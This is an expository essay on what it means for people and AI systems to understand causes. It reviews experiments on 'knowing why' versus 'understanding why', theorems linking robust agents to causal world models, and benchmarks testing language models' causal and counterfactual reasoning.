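Philosophers disagree about whether a boy who hears that faulty wiring burned down his house understands why it burned down. *Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) tested similar cases on people outside philosophy. In the first of its four experiments, with 142 participants, Richard has heard that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit, but he can't answer any further questions about it. Some participants rated whether he "knows why" the orbit has these oddities, and others rated whether he "understands why". Ratings for knowing were higher. In a version where Richard had never heard of the connection, both ratings were low and did not differ reliably. Both were also very low when he explained the orbit with a coherent set of false beliefs.

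In the second experiment, 99 people followed a story about a student called Edward, who learns over several days why the dinosaurs died out. At first he knows nothing about the cause. Then he learns that it was an asteroid, then that debris from the impact blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing, and finally the complete mechanism, including why other asteroids had no such effect. The ratings for knowing and understanding both rose at every stage, but from the second stage onwards the rating for knowing was higher.

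This supports Pritchard's view that "understands why" requires more than "knows why", at least in ordinary speech. It also supports Grimm, since people treated both as matters of degree, with no sharp cutoff that excluded the boy.

The other two experiments, with 65 and 47 participants, tested what people use such judgements for. Eight characters each lean on a keyboard by accident and make an X appear on the screen. The first knows least, the second can say only which keys did it, and the last knows more than anyone else about the software, the hardware and the physics. Participants judged whether each character knew why the X appeared, whether he understood why, and whether he would be a good person to consult. Judgements of knowing and of understanding predicted about equally well whether he would be good to consult on how to produce an X (average correlations of 0.865 and 0.864). Understanding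 was the better predictor of whether he would be good to consult on a technical problem (0.735 against 0.678), and the gap was larger in the fourth experiment (0.72 against 0.62).

Wilkenfeld and colleagues infer that people say someone understands something partly to mark her as an expert worth consulting on related problems. They acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove this. Another weakness is that in two of the four experiments they excluded more people than they kept, some for wrongly answering simple questions about the stories.

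In these stories, deeper knowledge always means knowing more about how the cause produces the effect, not about what led to the cause, such as why the asteroid was heading for Earth or why the man leaned on the keyboard. The results therefore suggest that people would hesitate to say the infection system understands if it had no information about how an infection raises the temperature. They give no reason to think that people would hesitate because it lacked information about the germ.

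The required depth may also vary with the audience. "An asteroid hit the Earth" might satisfy a class of seven-year-olds, but not a conference of geologists. Kelp argues that the threshold for saying that someone understands depends on context. Wilkenfeld and colleagues agree, but none of their experiments varies the community in which people make that judgement.

In the stories, participants read exactly what each character could and could not explain, but someone who consults an expert or an AI system has to guess this from a few answers. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they trust the source, and may believe they already know whatever they could easily learn by asking an AI. A doctor who gets a fluent account of a puzzling case, with no gaps, could overestimate both the system's understanding and her own.

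## Theorems on how much causal structure success requires

We can assume that an AI system succeeds at a certain range of tasks and prove mathematically what information this requires, rather than guess what the system contains from a few of its answers. The required information depends heavily on the range of tasks.

### What the proximate cause is enough for

Suppose that in the fever chain, exposed people become infected with probability 0.5 and unexposed people with probability 0.1. Infected people develop a fever with probability 0.8 and uninfected people with probability 0.05.

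Once a doctor knows that a patient is infected, the chance of fever is 0.8 whether or not the patient was exposed to the germ. Infection screens off exposure, so the infection system predicts fever just as well here without including the germ. Its prediction also stays correct however common exposure is. If 20 per cent of people are exposed in one town and 90 per cent in another, 80 per cent of infected people have a fever in both towns.

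The signs system does worse because a rule it learns in one town gives the wrong probability in the other. If the face flushes in 90 per cent of people with a fever and 10 per cent of people without one, the probability that someone with a flushed face has a fever is 0.67 in the first town and 0.85 in the second.

But the infection system cannot work out what would happen if people avoided the germ. For an exposed person, the chance of fever is

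0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425

and for an unexposed person it is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

Preventing exposure therefore lowers the chance of fever from 0.425 to 0.125. Only the chain system contains the 0.5 and the 0.1 needed to calculate this.

If there is also a direct arrow from exposure to fever, infection no longer screens off exposure. This could happen if the germ gives off a toxin that raises the temperature even in people it doesn't infect. For example, infected people might develop a fever with a probability of 0.9 if they were exposed to the germ and 0.6 if they caught the infection some other way. About 77 per cent of infected people would then have a fever in the first town and 89 per cent in the second, so what the infection system learned in one town would be wrong in the other. Observing infection and intervening to cause it would also give different fever rates.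 If an experimenter in the first town infected people chosen at random, by a route that avoided the places where the germ is usually found, only 66 per cent would develop a fever, because fewer of them would have been exposed to the toxin.

On the new graph, exposure is also a parent of fever, so the infection system is now missing one of fever's proximate causes. A system's predictions are guaranteed to carry over to new conditions only if it has all the parents of the effect and nothing changes how those parents produce it.

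### Predictors restricted to causes

In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen used this property to find causes, with a method called invariant causal prediction. They compare data from several environments and look for sets of variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. If nothing has intervened on the outcome and no hidden cause interferes, the outcome's direct causes form such a set. A variable in every set that passes this test is therefore probably a cause.

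In 2024 Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested whether models restricted to causes cope better with new conditions, as one might expect. They used 16 prediction tasks, with data on subjects such as health, employment and education. For each task they trained some models only on variables they judged to be causes of the outcome, and others on every available variable. The models with every variable predicted better in all 16 tasks, both in the place where they were trained and in new places. The causal models also did not lose less accuracy when they were tested in new places.

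This is consistent with the arithmetic of the two towns, which shows only that a prediction from the parents stays correct. It may not be the most accurate one available. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why methods based on invariance often lose to ordinary ones on realistic data. Researchers usually can't tell from the data which variables are invariant, and even when they can, those variables may predict the outcome only weakly.

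In the fever case, an infected patient has a 0.8 chance of fever, which rises to 0.97 if the patient's face is also flushed. The second figure is the same in both towns because a change in exposure doesn't affect how fevers redden faces. Infection and flushing together are therefore another, more informative invariant set. But a change that affects flushing itself can make the prediction wrong. In a foundry where heat reddens half of the people without a fever, the true chance for a flushed, infected worker is 0.88.

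Kostin and colleagues make the same point with skin cancer. If two groups of patients differ in skin tone, one symptom may look different in the second group while another stays the same, and a doctor may not know in advance which symptoms are safe to use. A few diagnosed patients from the second group can show which ones are. But if the better of two candidate diagnostic rules has an average squared error that is lower by Δ, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ patients, or about a hundred for a difference of 0.01. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably do it with far fewer. Causal knowledge helps most when conditions change a lot, because large changes tend to produce large differences between the rules. It may have helped so little in Nastl and Hardt's tasks partly because conditions changed only moderately.

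### What observation leaves open

All these calculations started from a known graph, which patient records alone could not supply. In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published the causal hierarchy theorem, a proof that observational data alone are normally insufficient for such calculations.

Pearl's hierarchy has three levels. The lowest covers what one observes, the middle covers what would happen after an intervention, and the top covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one if any two models that give the same answers at the lower level must also give the same answers at the higher one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a version of the result in which the models where this happens have measure zero. A causal model picked at random from any smooth probability distribution would therefore have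 probability zero of being one whose observations fix the effects of every intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) goes further for the step from observations to interventions, showing that without added assumptions observations never fix all of those effects.

A description of observations can lack much of the information needed to answer questions about interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every question about observations, but a description that answers every question about interventions must grow with the square of the number of variables. This is a worst case for learning from observation alone, and language models also train on reports of experiments.

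### What an agent that adapts must have learned

Richens and Everitt investigated whether a system without causal information could do well in a changed world. Neural networks exploit many kinds of regularity, and some of these might work just as well as causal information.

Richens and Everitt's agent makes a decision and receives a score, called its utility, which depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its policy is the rule that maps its observations to decisions. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best achievable. Interventions change the environment by setting a variable to a fixed value, shifting it by a fixed amount, or replacing each of its values with another, regardless of the values of the other variables. Richens and Everitt call a random choice among several interventions a mixture.

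Besides assuming that the decision doesn't affect the environment, they assume that no single policy is best under all conditions. Otherwise an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing. The variables must include every common cause of any two of them, though the agent need not observe every variable. They also assume the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so it would need at least the same information if it had to discover the change itself.

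Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

- If an agent decides optimally under every mixture of interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the ancestors of its utility.
- If its regret never exceeds a small amount δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing.
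- Conversely, a correct causal model is enough to work out the best policy after any such change, for any utility that depends on the same variables. An approximate model is enough for low regret.

The first two theorems hold for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced. In one example, a cause changes how widely its effect varies but not its average, and only the average matters to the decision.

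The proof shows how an outsider could extract the causal model by watching a system's decisions. Suppose a hospital system always decides optimally whether to prepare a bed for someone nobody has examined. Preparing the bed scores 7 points if the person develops a fever and loses 3 if not, while not preparing it scores 0. Preparing it is worthwhile when the chance of fever is above 0.3, because at 0.3 the expected gain (7 × 0.3) equals the expected loss (3 × 0.7).

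An observer now tells the system that, with probability q, someone has exposed the person to the germ, and that otherwise someone has blocked the fever. The chance of fever is then 0.425q. The system leaves the bed alone when q is 0 and prepares it when q is 1. It switches where 0.425q = 0.3, at q of about 0.706. An observer who doesn't know the 0.425 figure can find the switching point by trying different values of q, then divide 0.3 by 0.706 to get 0.425. If an intervention leaves fever unlikely, the observer mixes it with one that forces a fever rather than one that blocks it.

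| With probability q | Otherwise | Decision flips at q = | Chance of fever this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(infection = yes) | do(fever = no) | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| do(infection = no) | do(fever = yes) | 0.737 | 0.05 |
| do(exposure = yes) | do(fever = no) | 0.706 | 0.425 |
| do(exposure = no) | do(fever = yes) | 0.8 | 0.125 |

The rows for infection show how it affects fever. The observer can use them to take a step back along the chain. If exposed people become infected with probability x, then

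0.8x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.425

so x = 0.5. The same calculation for unexposed people gives 0.1. The observer now knows how exposure affects infection, although the score depends only on the bed and the fever. To look for a direct arrow from exposure to fever, the observer can set infection to yes and vary exposure. The flip stays at 0.375, so there is no such arrow. In a longer chain, the observer would go on in the same way from parents to their parents until no ancestors were left.

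The result covers distal causes because the agent must decide well when they change. The infection system could handle the two rows about infection perfectly, but it has no basis for deciding in the rows about exposure. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would yield a less complete model. Their theorems tie each part of the chain to changes that a system can handle only if it has information about that part, so they give no reason to think that every kind of success requires the whole chain.

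The result also implies that no training method can use observations alone to produce policies that are good under every change, unless it builds in further assumptions that happen to be true. Such policies would determine the causal graph. If a method could derive them from a set of patient records, the records would determine the graph too, but by the causal hierarchy theorem, observational records almost never do so.

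Richens and Everitt apply their result to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. She knows what the treatment does, but she cannot relearn her job there by making random decisions and seeing who gets worse. To keep judging accurately which patients are at risk, she must have a good idea of how diseases, symptoms and side effects cause one another. The theorem implies the same for a machine that does her job equally well.

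### What an agent with many goals must have learned

A system might instead stay in the same environment but receive new instructions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what such a system must have learned to carry them out. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and never acts at random. Each of its goals is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

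Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can estimate P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Take a delivery robot in a hospital where pressing the button brings the lift within a minute with a probability of 0.8. If δ is 0.2 and the robot can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most

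√( 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (100 × 0.8) ) = 0.063

With goals of 1,001 steps, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.02. At that length, it is at most 0.057 even for a robot with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9). Long tasks therefore require an agent to have an accurate model, even if it usually fails at them.

The proof again relies on finding where the robot's choice switches. The robot's goal is to press the button 100 times and have the lift come either at most r times or more than r times, and its first move commits it to one of these options. A competent robot bets on "more than" if r is 60 and on "at most" if r is 95. It switches when r is close to 80, so an observer learns that the lift comes about 80 per cent of the time.

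The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the button gives an electric shock once in a thousand presses, then with 101 steps and the same δ of 0.2, the permitted error is 0.005, five times the probability of a shock. A robot can therefore be competent without having learned that the shocks happen at all. In medicine, an AI system might fail to learn about rare side effects in the same way.

Agents that aim only at the next state are a separate case. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. A robot choosing between two lifts, for example, only needs to know which is more likely to come, so it will press the same button whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.1. A system that always makes the best immediate choice could therefore contain a ranking of its options but no world model, meaning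 no information from which to predict how its environment behaves. "Immediate" here refers to the effects of an action, so such an agent differs from a system that represents only the proximate causes of an event.

Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each agent learned from a record of random actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents achieved longer goals.

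### Why new conditions demand more than new goals

An agent that can pursue any goal in an environment may still not know enough to cope when the environment changes. Suppose a robot nurse reads each patient's chart once a day, and the chart records infection and fever. To plan a week of treatment, the robot needs the probability of each combination of infection and fever tomorrow, given today's chart and the drug it administers. It doesn't need to know whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection within a day. Richens and colleagues point out that almost any set of these transition probabilities is compatible with either causal direction.

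Then the hospital starts to cool its patients with cold baths, which the robot has never used or seen. The baths could affect the infection as well as the temperature, depending on which of the two causes the other. The robot's transition probabilities were enough for every goal it could pursue with its own drugs, but they don't show which causes which. They do contain some causal information, because they describe what happens when the robot acts. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal information such an agent needs.

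### Acting, guessing and remembering

The 2024 theorems did not cover tasks in which an agent's actions affect its environment, such as treating a patient or moving around a factory and transforming products. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model in these tasks too.

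An agent in a new place often has to work out what has changed. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026), a delivery rover trained in mild weather may not know whether friction or visibility is different. If it has a causal model, it can assign a probability to each possible change and update those probabilities as it observes more. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that standard planning methods still work when the agent does this. Causal information can therefore help an agent identify a change as well as respond to it.

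Real agents often choose at random and see only part of their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result about goals to such agents, provided that δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two options by coin toss, and its choices would carry no information. The guarantee is also weaker for such agents. For the hospital lift, with the same δ of 0.2, goals of 201 steps give an error of at most 0.073, whereas goals of 101 steps give at most 0.063 for an agent that never chooses at random.

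Cifuentes discusses a strange consequence of the extension. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, its choices between goals must still reveal the transition probabilities. After its first move, however, the best such agent can wander at random, because it will eventually press the button enough times by accident. It may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

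Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions at the same place, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them when the agent reaches that place. A further theorem shows that if the memory also suffices to estimate the value of certain test goals, one can approximately decode from it what each action would do next.

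They tested this in a small simulated maze, where a corridor leads to a fork and the goal lies up or down. In half of the runs, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory reached the goal in only 19 per cent of runs, worse than guessing, because it often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded in 75 to 88 per cent. On their first visit to the fork, their memory held no information about which controls they had, because they hadn't tried them yet. When they returned after trying one arm, a simple classifier could identify the controls from their internal state with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy. The memory theorem requires agents to remember only distinctions that affect the choice of action, so two environments that work differently but call for the same actions can look identical in memory.

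### Information that a system may not use

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. According to Richens and colleagues, its theorem is much weaker than the claim people often cite it to prove, that anything that controls its surroundings must contain a model of them. The theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a policy without randomness. Conant and Ashby interpret that policy as a model, but it could be the same action in every state, so a heater stuck at full would count as a model of a house so cold that full heat is always best.

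The newer theorems avoid this difficulty. Richens and Everitt assume that no single policy is best under all conditions, which excludes the stuck heater, and they recover a particular graph with particular probabilities. A related objection still applies, because what an observer can work out from a system's behaviour need not be represented inside the system or affect what it does. In the bed example, the system might contain a long list of situations with a decision beside each. The observer could still extract 0.425, but the observer would be doing the arithmetic, and nothing in the list would stand for infection. Similarly, Euclid's axioms determine that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but a pupil who has memorised the axioms may not know this.

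Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their proof shows that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. They recover the environment's true behaviour, which may differ from any model the agent relies on. In 2024, Richens and Everitt made the bolder claim that there is no robust control without "understanding", but they defined the word there as having learned a causal model. The proofs don't address the philosophical question of whether that is enough for understanding.

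One reply is that no real system could store such a list. Cifuentes calculates that even an environment with two states and two actions has roughly 10⁷⁷ possible goals of only two steps. A network that handled even a fair sample of goals in a larger world would have to compute its choices from something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This is plausible but goes beyond the theorem. The proof of the bound uses only a small set of goals for each probability, and a list could cover those. The memory result comes closer to answering the objection because it concerns the agent's internal state, but it doesn't show whether the agent plans with what it stores either. Researchers have to intervene inside a network to find out, and some have found networks that do use an internal model.

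The theorems also apply only to an agent that does nearly as well as possible after every change in a large class, or at every goal up to a certain length. An ordinary medical exam tests neither ability, so the theorems do not show that a language model that passed one contains the causal chain from germ to fever, or even the step from infection to fever.

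## Tests of models' answers to causal questions

Most medical exam questions are about diagnosis and treatment. Since 2023, researchers have written tests for language models that also cover what would happen if someone changed a cause, or what would have happened if someone had changed it.

### How the tests work

Many of these tests follow Pearl's three levels. For the fever example, the questions might look like this:

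| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A patient's face is flushed. Is a fever more likely? | Yes |
| Intervention | A nurse paints a patient's face red. Does this make a fever more likely? | No |
| What would have happened | An infected patient has a fever. Would she probably have had one without the infection? | No |

A model could answer all three from what it has read about fevers. To separate reasoning from recall, researchers also write questions about causes that contradict common sense or that no text describes. CLadder, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, generates ten types of yes-or-no questions from causal graphs. In a familiar item, blowing out a candle makes a room dark, and the model must answer whether the room would be dark if nobody had blown it out. In a reversed item, having a brother makes the room dark. Other versions replace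 the nouns with invented words.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, use invented words throughout, in 1,200 questions about chains of five to nine events. One of them comes to this:

- Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk.
- Plog happens when Druk doesn't, and it brings about Skrim.
- Either Skrim or Druk is enough to produce Zimb, which leads to Yurd and then to Wrox.
- If neither Nuv nor Splee happened, would there still be Wrox?

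Without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, and Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox follow. The correct answer is therefore yes. Chen and colleagues report a wrong answer from a model that correctly worked out that Druk was absent but then treated Plog as absent too.

CLadder and CounterBench state the causal graph in the question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes CLadder as a closed setting for this reason. A high score would show that a model can reason from a graph it is given, but the model might still have the wrong graph for a real disease.

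### The dispute of 2023

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did well on several older causal tests. Given the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, it correctly identified the cause in 97 per cent of pairs. It also correctly answered 92 per cent of a set of what-if questions.

Matej Zečević and colleagues replied the same year that such models may be "causal parrots". For example, many texts state that temperature depends on altitude. A model trained to predict text learns a correlation between these words that happens to reflect a causal fact. It can then repeat the fact without representing anything about mountains or air.

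That may well explain the 97 per cent, but most people also learned about altitude and temperature from a book or a teacher, so we can't tell whether someone understands a statement from where they got it. We have to see what else they can do with it, as with the boy and the faulty wiring.

The first tests with new content supported the sceptics. On CLadder, where guessing gets 50 per cent, GPT-3.5 scored 52.2 per cent and GPT-4 scored 62.0, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). In Corr2Cause, another test by Jin and colleagues, models had to judge whether a causal claim followed from a list of which variables were correlated. Seventeen models did little better than guessing. Extra training on such questions greatly improved the results, but not when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions.

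### High scores and possible shortcuts

Recent models do far better on CLadder. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the program. The table shows the percentage of correct answers overall and for three of the ten question types.

| System | All types | Effect of an intervention | What would have happened, no chance involved | Collider bias |
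|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 74.9 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 98.5 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.5, answering at once | 81.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 99.1 | 93.4 | 69.7 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 48.6 | 100.0 |

Collider bias arises when two separate causes share an effect. Infection and heatstroke both cause fever, so among people with a fever, those without an infection are more likely to have heatstroke, although neither condition affects the other.

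Invented or reversed content no longer makes much difference to GPT-5.5 when it uses reasoning. It got 94.1 per cent on Jin and colleagues' questions with invented words and 95.2 per cent on the reversed ones. Smaller models, and models that answer without reasoning first, still make the mistakes that earlier models made. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* reports that five such models answered CLadder's intervention questions as if they were about association, at rates from 31 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano.

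Clarke and colleagues nevertheless think the high scores probably come from shortcuts. Their main evidence is the random forest in the last row of the table. A random forest is a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees. Theirs scored 86.8 per cent using only surface features, such as the length of the question, the first few probabilities and whether words like "increase" appeared. Comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many intervention questions, and the right answer to a collider bias question depends only on whether it contains a "not". CLadder questions have been online since 2023, so models could have picked up these patterns in training. When Clarke and colleagues trained four small models on 16,000 examples, the models' scores rose from between 52 and 64 per cent to above 94 per cent.

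The same table also has evidence against this explanation. The random forest could only guess at the deterministic questions about what would have happened, but GPT-5.5 got 94 per cent of them right. Another shortcut might exist, but this method didn't find one. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 30 per cent of the collider questions, which is odd if it picked up CLadder's patterns, because the collider pattern is the easiest. Comparing two probabilities is also the correct method whenever no hidden factor affects both the cause and the effect, so it isn't always a shortcut.

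Clarke and colleagues also removed the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities that the calculation needs, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A system that only calculated would have dropped to 50 per cent. But a well-informed person forced to answer yes or no would also guess from the story, and would often be right. *CausalT5k* (2026) avoids this problem by also testing whether models decline to answer when they should.

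In their most worrying result, GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", a change that should not affect causal reasoning. On a nearly identical question with different variables, it was right only 8 per cent of the time.

### Chance scores on CounterBench

Newer models seem to do no better than GPT-4o on CounterBench, where guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o scored 52.8 per cent in 2025. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 50.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 per cent, both with reasoning.

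These models can probably follow nine events. Chen and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score to 89.4 per cent without further training, by giving it worked examples and telling it to list the graph, fill in the known values, work forwards and check the result. A simpler list of steps had raised it to 75.8 per cent. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer and gave no such guidance. The two doctoral students who got 97.75 per cent on a sample of the questions had first studied practice examples and guidelines. The questions have conventions that a newcomer could miss, above all that an event never happens without its stated causes. In everyday English, "smoking causes cancer" doesn't imply that only smokers get cancer. The chance scores may mostly reflect the instructions, though only a test of the newer models with Chen and colleagues' prompt could confirm this.

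CounterBench's basic questions concern distal causes, asking whether the last event in a chain would occur without the first. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added events, and *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found a sharp drop as the number of intermediate steps grew. Length by itself now seems to matter less. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen freely downloadable models on chains of logical steps, and most were perfect or nearly perfect up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, the five models that answer directly were still perfect, while one small reasoning model's accuracy fell to 70 per cent.

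A causal chain is harder than a logical one because it can fail even when each link is correct. *Com²* (2025) uses two ways this can happen. First, an effect may be too weak to cause the next event. A few germs can cause a slight infection, and infections can cause fevers, but a slight infection may not cause one. Second, the two links may belong to different situations, so they would never occur together.

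### Questions without a given graph

Real questions rarely come with a causal graph. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single right answer, so the researchers scored the reasoning. Half of the score depends on whether the answer's text supports each causal step it contains, and half on how well the answer covers the points that a good answer to that question should include, such as the main mechanisms.

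Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. All six did better on questions about science and technology than on questions about history and society. The most common fault in weak answers was a missing or unsupported link between a cause and a later effect, which affected 49 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

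The first half of the score measures whether the text supports a step, and a writer can leave out a step that they could easily supply if asked. A score of 64.6 therefore doesn't mean that 35 per cent of the causal claims were false. GPT-5.4 did the grading and may favour a closely related model, though its scores correlated well with people's (0.83, against 0.94 between two people). No one has reported a score for answers written by human experts, so it is unclear how far these models fall short of a good answer.

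*Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) tested models by having them fill in the missing links between a cause and a distant effect. The length of the chain affected the quality of the links, but how much, and in which direction, varied between models. So far, the evidence that models are weak at finding intermediate causes is stronger than the evidence that they are weak at following the ones they are given.

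### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler worked out in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained why with a law of gravitation that also covers falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits also learned the force that causes them.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. Each token stood for one of 7,000 segments of an axis, about two million kilometres wide.

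The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position on new solar systems. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task and examined how it generalised. Scientists who know the law can work out many new quantities from a few examples, so a network that had learned it should do the same. In the first test, the new quantities were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine how a planet moves. Across 100 small sets of examples, the network often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

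The second test used the force itself. For our own solar system, the network saw the true force at 1 per cent of the points and had to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on forces from 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies. With m₁ and m₂ for the two masses and r for the distance between them, the results were:

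| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on that method's predictions recovered Newton's law for all five galaxies.

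They also ran a smaller test on three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't mention that the values were forces. Most predictions were poor, although the formulas that fitted them were simpler than those in the table.

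The models could have solved this with very little arithmetic. In the prompt that Vafa and colleagues print, two points have given values, and multiplying each value by the squared distance gives about 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at the final point gives the missing value, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text, so their problem was recognising where it applied.

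### Whether the orbit network missed the cause

The orbit network seems a clear case of correct outputs without the deeper cause. An ellipse describes a planet's path but doesn't cause it, so a system that only continued ellipses would be more like the signs system than the infection system. It would also fail to predict the effects of some interventions. For example, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would barely escape if its star suddenly lost half its mass, which can't be worked out from the shape of the old orbit alone.

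The five formulas in the table show that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the network contained five other laws. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and when predictions are mostly error, that formula will fit the error.

Another objection is that the orbits didn't contain the necessary information. A light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same path around a star, so the path reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this. In the test with 9,000 systems, they gave the network two true force values from each system it would have to predict. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again found a wrong law.

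Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. It represented space as 7,000 tokens, so it started with no information about which positions were close together, and it never learned this well. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added small errors to the training data so that the network would learn to correct its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

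Researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the internal activity of a network given 100 past positions, but they could read the force less well. The reverse was true for a network given only two positions. The first network had learned something like Kepler's description and the second something like Newton's. This refutes any general claim that such networks can't learn about forces. But all the planets in this simulation orbited the same kind of star, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position, which made it easier to learn. Also, a network's predictions may not depend on a quantity that researchers can read from its activity.

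Liu and colleagues also found that the network with the longer record made better long-range predictions. A long enough stretch of the path determines the rest of it, so knowing the star's mass and the force would not improve the prediction. Training a network only to predict undisturbed orbits therefore does little to make it learn the force. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone rarely determine what an intervention would do.

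### Explaining a concept and applying it

The three language models had presumably read the law but didn't apply it. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues looked for this gap in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested seven models on 32 concepts, including literary devices, ideas from game theory and psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time but didn't always apply them correctly. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

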